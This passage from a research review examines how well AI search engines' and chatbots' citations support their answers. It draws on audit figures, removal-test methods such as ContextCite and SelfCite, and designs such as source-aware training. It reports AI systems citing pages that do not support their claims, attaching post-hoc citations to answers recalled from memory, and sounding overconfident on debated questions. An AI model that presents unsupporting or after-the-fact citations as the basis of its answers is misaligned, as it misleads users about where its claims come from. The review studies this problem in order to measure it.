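The citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50 percent. Precision is 3/4, or 75 percent, because A, B and C count and D doesn't. B and C each support only half of their sentence, but both count because together they support all of it.

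All four sentences are true, so low recall doesn't mean that an answer is wrong. A chatbot could also score 100 percent on both measures with a false answer, by repeating the Great Wall myth and citing the travel blog.

The example is close to what Liu and colleagues found. In early 2023 they sent 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human judges found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences (recall), and 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it cited said only that the telescope had confirmed its first such planet.

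Responses that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some engines copied closely from the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it often doesn't answer the question.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues (2025) automated the check for medical answers with SourceCheckup. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they found that between 50 and 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30 percent of individual statements. The two figures are compatible because a single unsupported statement means that the response is not fully supported. If each statement independently has a 30 percent chance of being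 unsupported, a response with three statements has a 66 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine public systems in August 2025, including "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They asked each system 303 questions, 168 on debated topics and 135 from experts in various fields. For every answer, they built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One records which sources the statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Comparing the grids shows which cited sources don't support the statement and which supporting sources weren't cited. The table gives results for five deep research agents and for GPT-5 in its ordinary search mode.

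| System | Statements per answer | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 search | 34.9 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 53.6% | 50.3% |

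Some of these numbers are hard to believe. Perplexity's agent made about six citations per answer, three or four of them accurate, and about seven relevant statements. If 97.5 percent of those statements had no support, nearly all of the accurate citations must have belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3 percent in the results table but 40.3 percent in the text. A language model made the roughly 80,000 judgements of support, and on a sample of 100, its judgements had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The audit is good evidence that many citations fail, but it is not a reliable ranking of products.

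In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific facts they were cited for only 39 to 77 percent of the time. Letting the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

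Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, but their method of counting may explain some of the decline. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their software also applies it to every uncited sentence before it. A longer report probably has more sentences that the citation was not meant to cover, and each of those can count as a failure.

Other audits found much lower failure rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues (not the Apertus team) judged about 11 percent of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy, measured with an earlier framework called FACT, was 78 percent for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94 percent for Claude with search.

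Audits use different judges as well as different systems and questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models gave in answers to unsolved biomedical questions. All of the cited papers existed. One judging model rated 37.4 percent as supporting the claim, 46.7 percent as supporting part of it and 15.9 percent as the wrong paper. A second judge rated 10.6 percent as the wrong paper. By the first judge's ratings, the failure rate is 16 percent if partial support counts as success and 63 percent if it doesn't.

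*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that cutting off a source at a fixed length before the judge reads it raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold, because the supporting sentence may come after the cutoff. The paper also tested an automatic filter for bad citations. Tuned to catch 90 percent of claims paired with an obviously wrong passage, the filter caught only 37 percent of the unsupported claims that people had labelled, which were harder to spot.

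Despite these disagreements, the audits indicate that invented links are now a smaller problem than links to real pages, often on the right topic, that don't support the answer's claims. Invented links made up 1 to 2 percent of citations in Amani and colleagues' data and 3 to 13 percent in the study of reference hallucinations. A user can check a claim by reading the cited page, but a link alone is weak evidence that the page supports it.

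Supported claims still tend to be more accurate. Amani and colleagues split chatbot replies into single claims and checked each one against the pages the search returned. Across platforms, 30 to 46 percent of claims were supported by the citation right after them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent were supported only by pages the chatbot retrieved but never cited. At least 15 to 20 percent were not supported by any of the pages.

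A judging model then rated the claims' factual accuracy on a scale that goes up to 5. For ChatGPT, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, those supported only by an uncited page averaged 3.33, and those with no support averaged 2.84. The ratings depended more on whether a supporting page existed than on whether the answer cited it. This agrees with the evidence from corpus counts that well-documented claims are more often right, although a model's accuracy ratings are weaker evidence than checks against an answer key.

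### Whether the cited page caused the answer

A model can answer a question from memory and then cite a retrieved document because it matches the answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, for example, it might answer Berlin from memory and cite a page that says the same. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Some systems write the whole answer before looking for sources, so their citations can't be faithful in this sense, even when they are accurate.

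Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real questions from Google users, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document that didn't contain the relevant fact. They asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for that phrase.

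The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when it was a random document, 57 percent when it was one the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55 percent when it was one the model had cited for something else. The model seems to have attached many citations by matching words, at least when the document was on the right subject.

The 57 percent figure is the rate in one condition of an artificial test, not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations, although Wallat and colleagues describe it as the share of citations that may lack faithfulness. The added phrase may also have made a page about penguins look like reasonable support. The researchers tested only one model, in a compressed form. More direct evidence comes from a model's internals. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that a model's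 choice to cite a passage does not always match whether it drew the statement from that passage.

For a user who opens the cited page, what caused the model's answer may not matter much. If the page is reliable and gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, the user has good grounds to believe the figure even if the model guessed it. The cause matters more when the user trusts the link without opening it, or can't easily judge whether the page supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical documents as examples. The cause also matters for whether the model was entitled to be confident, because a citation it added afterwards is a rationale for the answer rather than its basis.

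### Removing text from the prompt

Testing whether a model used a retrieved page is fairly simple. A researcher can take the page out of the prompt, run the same model again, and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for individual sentences:

1. They split the retrieved text into sentences.
2. They make several copies of the prompt, each of which keeps a random half or so of the sentences.
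3. For each copy, they calculate the probability *p* that the model would give its original answer, and convert it to log *p*/(1 − *p*), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. They fit a simple formula that predicts this number by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The weight is the sentence's attribution score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the problem because usually only a few sentences affect a given statement. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough to score a context of 98 sentences.

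Random removal also works when there is a small amount of redundancy. Suppose two sentences both give the moon's diameter, and the model answers "3,475 kilometres" with a probability of 0.95 if either is in the prompt and 0.5 if neither is. A leave-one-out test would give both sentences a score of zero, because removing only one changes nothing. But a random half of the text omits both sentences a quarter of the time, and a fitted formula without LASSO's shrinkage would give each a score of about 1.5. With ten such sentences the method would work poorly, because all ten would be missing from only one prompt in 1,024.

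Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use a similar test to improve the citations a model writes. They score a citation on two points. The citation is necessary if removing the cited sentences makes the statement much less probable, and sufficient if the statement stays probable when those sentences are the only context. In logarithms, the two scores add up to

reward = log *p*(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log *p*(statement, given everything else)

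If the probability is 0.85 with only the cited sentences and 0.30 without them, the reward is log(0.85/0.30), or 1.04. A citation to an irrelevant sentence might give probabilities of 0.35 and 0.90, for a reward of −0.94.

The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model suggest up to ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer high-reward citations, using 2,000 documents with questions and no human labels. They measured citation F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 60 percent for the four sentences about the moon. Combining both techniques raised F1 from 73.8 to 79.1 percent, averaged over five sets of questions. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, so rewarding citations for causing a statement led to citations that supported it better.

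Chuang and colleagues also report results for ContextCite. When they simply asked Llama 3.1 8B to cite sentences, its F1 was 19.7 percent. When the citations were instead the sentences ContextCite found the model had relied on, F1 was 64.3 percent with 32 altered prompts and 68.9 percent with 256. Some of the difference may come from a small model's difficulty with the citation format, but when the text that influences an answer is in the prompt, it evidently supports the answer much of the time. Influential training examples are much less likely to state the fact in the answer.

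Removal tests can also show that an answer didn't come from the prompt. If the model gives "3,475 kilometres" a probability of 0.97 with the almanac page and 0.95 without it, the page was barely needed, and the model must have learned the answer, or how to guess it, during training. The test can't show whether the model is recalling thousands of pages or guessing very confidently. Someone would have to check the training data to find out.

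### Why the same test is so expensive for training data

Removing a page from a prompt requires one more run of an existing model. For 32 altered prompts of 3,000 tokens each, the model reads 96,000 tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading, so the whole test takes as much computation as training the model on 32,000 tokens. Training it once on the 15 trillion tokens of the Apertus corpus would take nearly half a billion times as much, and a removal test on training data needs many such training runs.

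The result is also much cleaner, because the model's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, so any change in probability comes from the missing text and not from random variation between training runs. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can measure the effect directly, so there is little need for an approximation like an influence function. The prompt is also far smaller than the training data. A model might have been trained on ten thousand pages that state the moon's diameter, but it usually has only a handful in its context.

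### Designs that combine memory and citation

Some designs try to make knowledge from training as easy to cite as a retrieved page. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides tracing methods into two groups. Posterior-based methods, which include influence functions, work backwards from a finished model. Prior-based methods put markers into the data or the model before training and look for them in the output.

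Source-aware training applies the second idea to facts. The developer attaches an identifier, such as a short code, to each training document and trains the model to produce it along with any fact recalled from that document. A model that gives the moon's diameter would also cite an almanac page from its training data. The developer can then check whether the page gives the same diameter, without computing a gradient for the whole corpus.

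Pang and colleagues describe attribution by markers as explicit and even deterministic, though it requires developers to change how they prepare data or train models. That description seems too generous when the model has to recall the marker. The model generates the identifier token by token, like the rest of its answer, so it could produce a plausible but wrong one. It could also guess the diameter and then name a page that happens to give it, which would be post-rationalization again. A matching page would show that the training data supports the claim, but a developer would still need to retrain without the page to show that the answer depended on it. When a fact has ten thousand sources, it is also unclear which identifier the model should give.

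A developer could also train a model to hold as few facts as possible, so that it has to rely on documents in its prompt. This would make citations much easier to interpret. If the model can't recall the moon's diameter, an answer that matches the retrieved page almost certainly came from the page, and removing the page should leave the model unable to answer. The model should also say that it doesn't know when the search finds nothing. But such a model would depend entirely on the quality of the search, and it would need enough background knowledge to write good queries and understand what it reads. The boundary between facts and that kind of knowledge is not obvious. The examples of priors in fact tracing suggest that a model could also keep guessing from names and common answers after losing the facts.

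*HART* (Liang, 2026) starts from passages that annotators have already marked as false. It classifies the type of each error, assigns a mechanism such as "entity mismatch" or "reasoning failure", and searches for evidence that bears on the claim. For errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first document that HART returned matched the annotated evidence 80 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for BM25. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rates were 75 and 10 percent.

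The useful part of HART is its search, which can return evidence that contradicts a claim, whereas an ordinary citation system looks for pages that agree with it. That would help with popular falsehoods such as the Great Wall myth, where a user needs to see a page debunking the claim. However, the collection of 34,943 documents came from the evidence that annotators had attached to these same errors, so it always contained a relevant document.

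HART's account of causes is much weaker. About 84 percent of the errors in the dataset have the same label, "fabrication heuristic", so a program that always gave that label would be slightly more accurate than HART's classifier, which was right 83 percent of the time. The labels also come from reading the text, and the method doesn't examine the model's training data or internal states. The final stage, which Liang calls causal tracing, links an error to the facts that correct it, not to whatever produced it.

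### The three approaches compared

| | Influence scores | Corpus counts | Retrieved citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the text cause the answer?** | They estimate this, but no one has validated the estimate for single answers learned in pretraining | They can't tell | Not by themselves, though removing the text from the prompt can show it |
| **Does the text state the claim?** | For about half of facts, at least one of the ten top passages does | Often the passage only mentions both names | It is meant to, but audits find many failures |
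| **Can a user check it?** | A user can read the passages if the corpus is public, but can't easily check the ranking | Yes, if the corpus is public | Yes, by opening the page |
| **Does it work with closed training data?** | Only for the developer | Only with another model's corpus as a substitute | Yes |
| **What does it cost?** | From one gradient per training page to several training runs per answer | One index per corpus, then milliseconds per search | One or more web searches, plus a few dozen runs of the model for a removal test |

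Suppose a model with no search tool gives the diameter of an obscure moon of Uranus as 20 kilometres, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The figure is correct, and it appears on two pages in the training data, one of which is a copy of the other.

A corpus search finds both pages, but one is a copy of the other, so an auditor would conclude that the claim has a single source. Models often get facts with so little support wrong, so a confidence of 0.95 looks too high, but the model may have memorized the page.

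Accurate influence scores could settle that. If they ranked pages about other small moons well above the two that give the figure, the model was probably guessing and its confidence was undeserved. With present methods, the auditor couldn't rule out that the ranking had missed the right pages.

Now suppose the model gets a search tool, finds an observatory's table that lists the diameter as 20 kilometres, and gives the same answer with a link. In a removal test, the probability of "20 kilometres" is 0.96 with the table and 0.15 without it, so this time the answer depends on the table. The user can open the link, and a confidence of 0.95 is now reasonable. Although the citation doesn't show that the model was entitled to its earlier confidence, it gives the model a better basis for a new answer, which is more useful to most users.

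If the table had listed 32 kilometres and the model had still answered 20 with the same link, the user could have opened the link and caught the mistake in a few seconds. Neither of the other methods gives an ordinary user a comparable way to check an answer.

### What citations leave out

Chatbots still answer many questions from memory. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of them, but GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140. The judging model rated GPT-5.3-chat's 860 answers without a search higher for factual accuracy than its answers with one (3.97 against 3.50 out of 5), probably because GPT-5.3-chat searched when the question was harder. Discarding every answer without a citation would therefore lose many good ones.

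A system could look for sources after the model has answered, which would often be enough to check the claim. But a developer deciding how far to trust the model's future answers from memory, including those that nobody will look up, needs to know whether it tends to recall such facts or guess them. Counts and influence scores at least address that question, while a removal test on the prompt can't, because the knowledge is in the parameters.

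How confident some AI products sound also seems to depend on something other than how well their cited sources support their answers. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues scored how confident the answers to debated questions sounded, and counted an answer as overconfident if it gave only one side and sounded as sure as possible. Perplexity's search mode sounded very confident more than 90 percent of the time. The sources cited by Copilot's Think Deeper mode failed to support most of its relevant statements, and 94.8 percent of its answers gave only one side, but none counted as overconfident.

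A developer could start with the easier test of removing any instruction to be direct from the company's prompt, since the tone may come from there. If the model then hedged more, the instruction was at least part of the cause. If it sounded just as sure, the habit probably came from training, and the developer would have to trace it to post-training examples, as Xia and colleagues tried to do with TracVC. The same kind of tracing might find the examples that taught a model to attach a link to a claim it would have made anyway.
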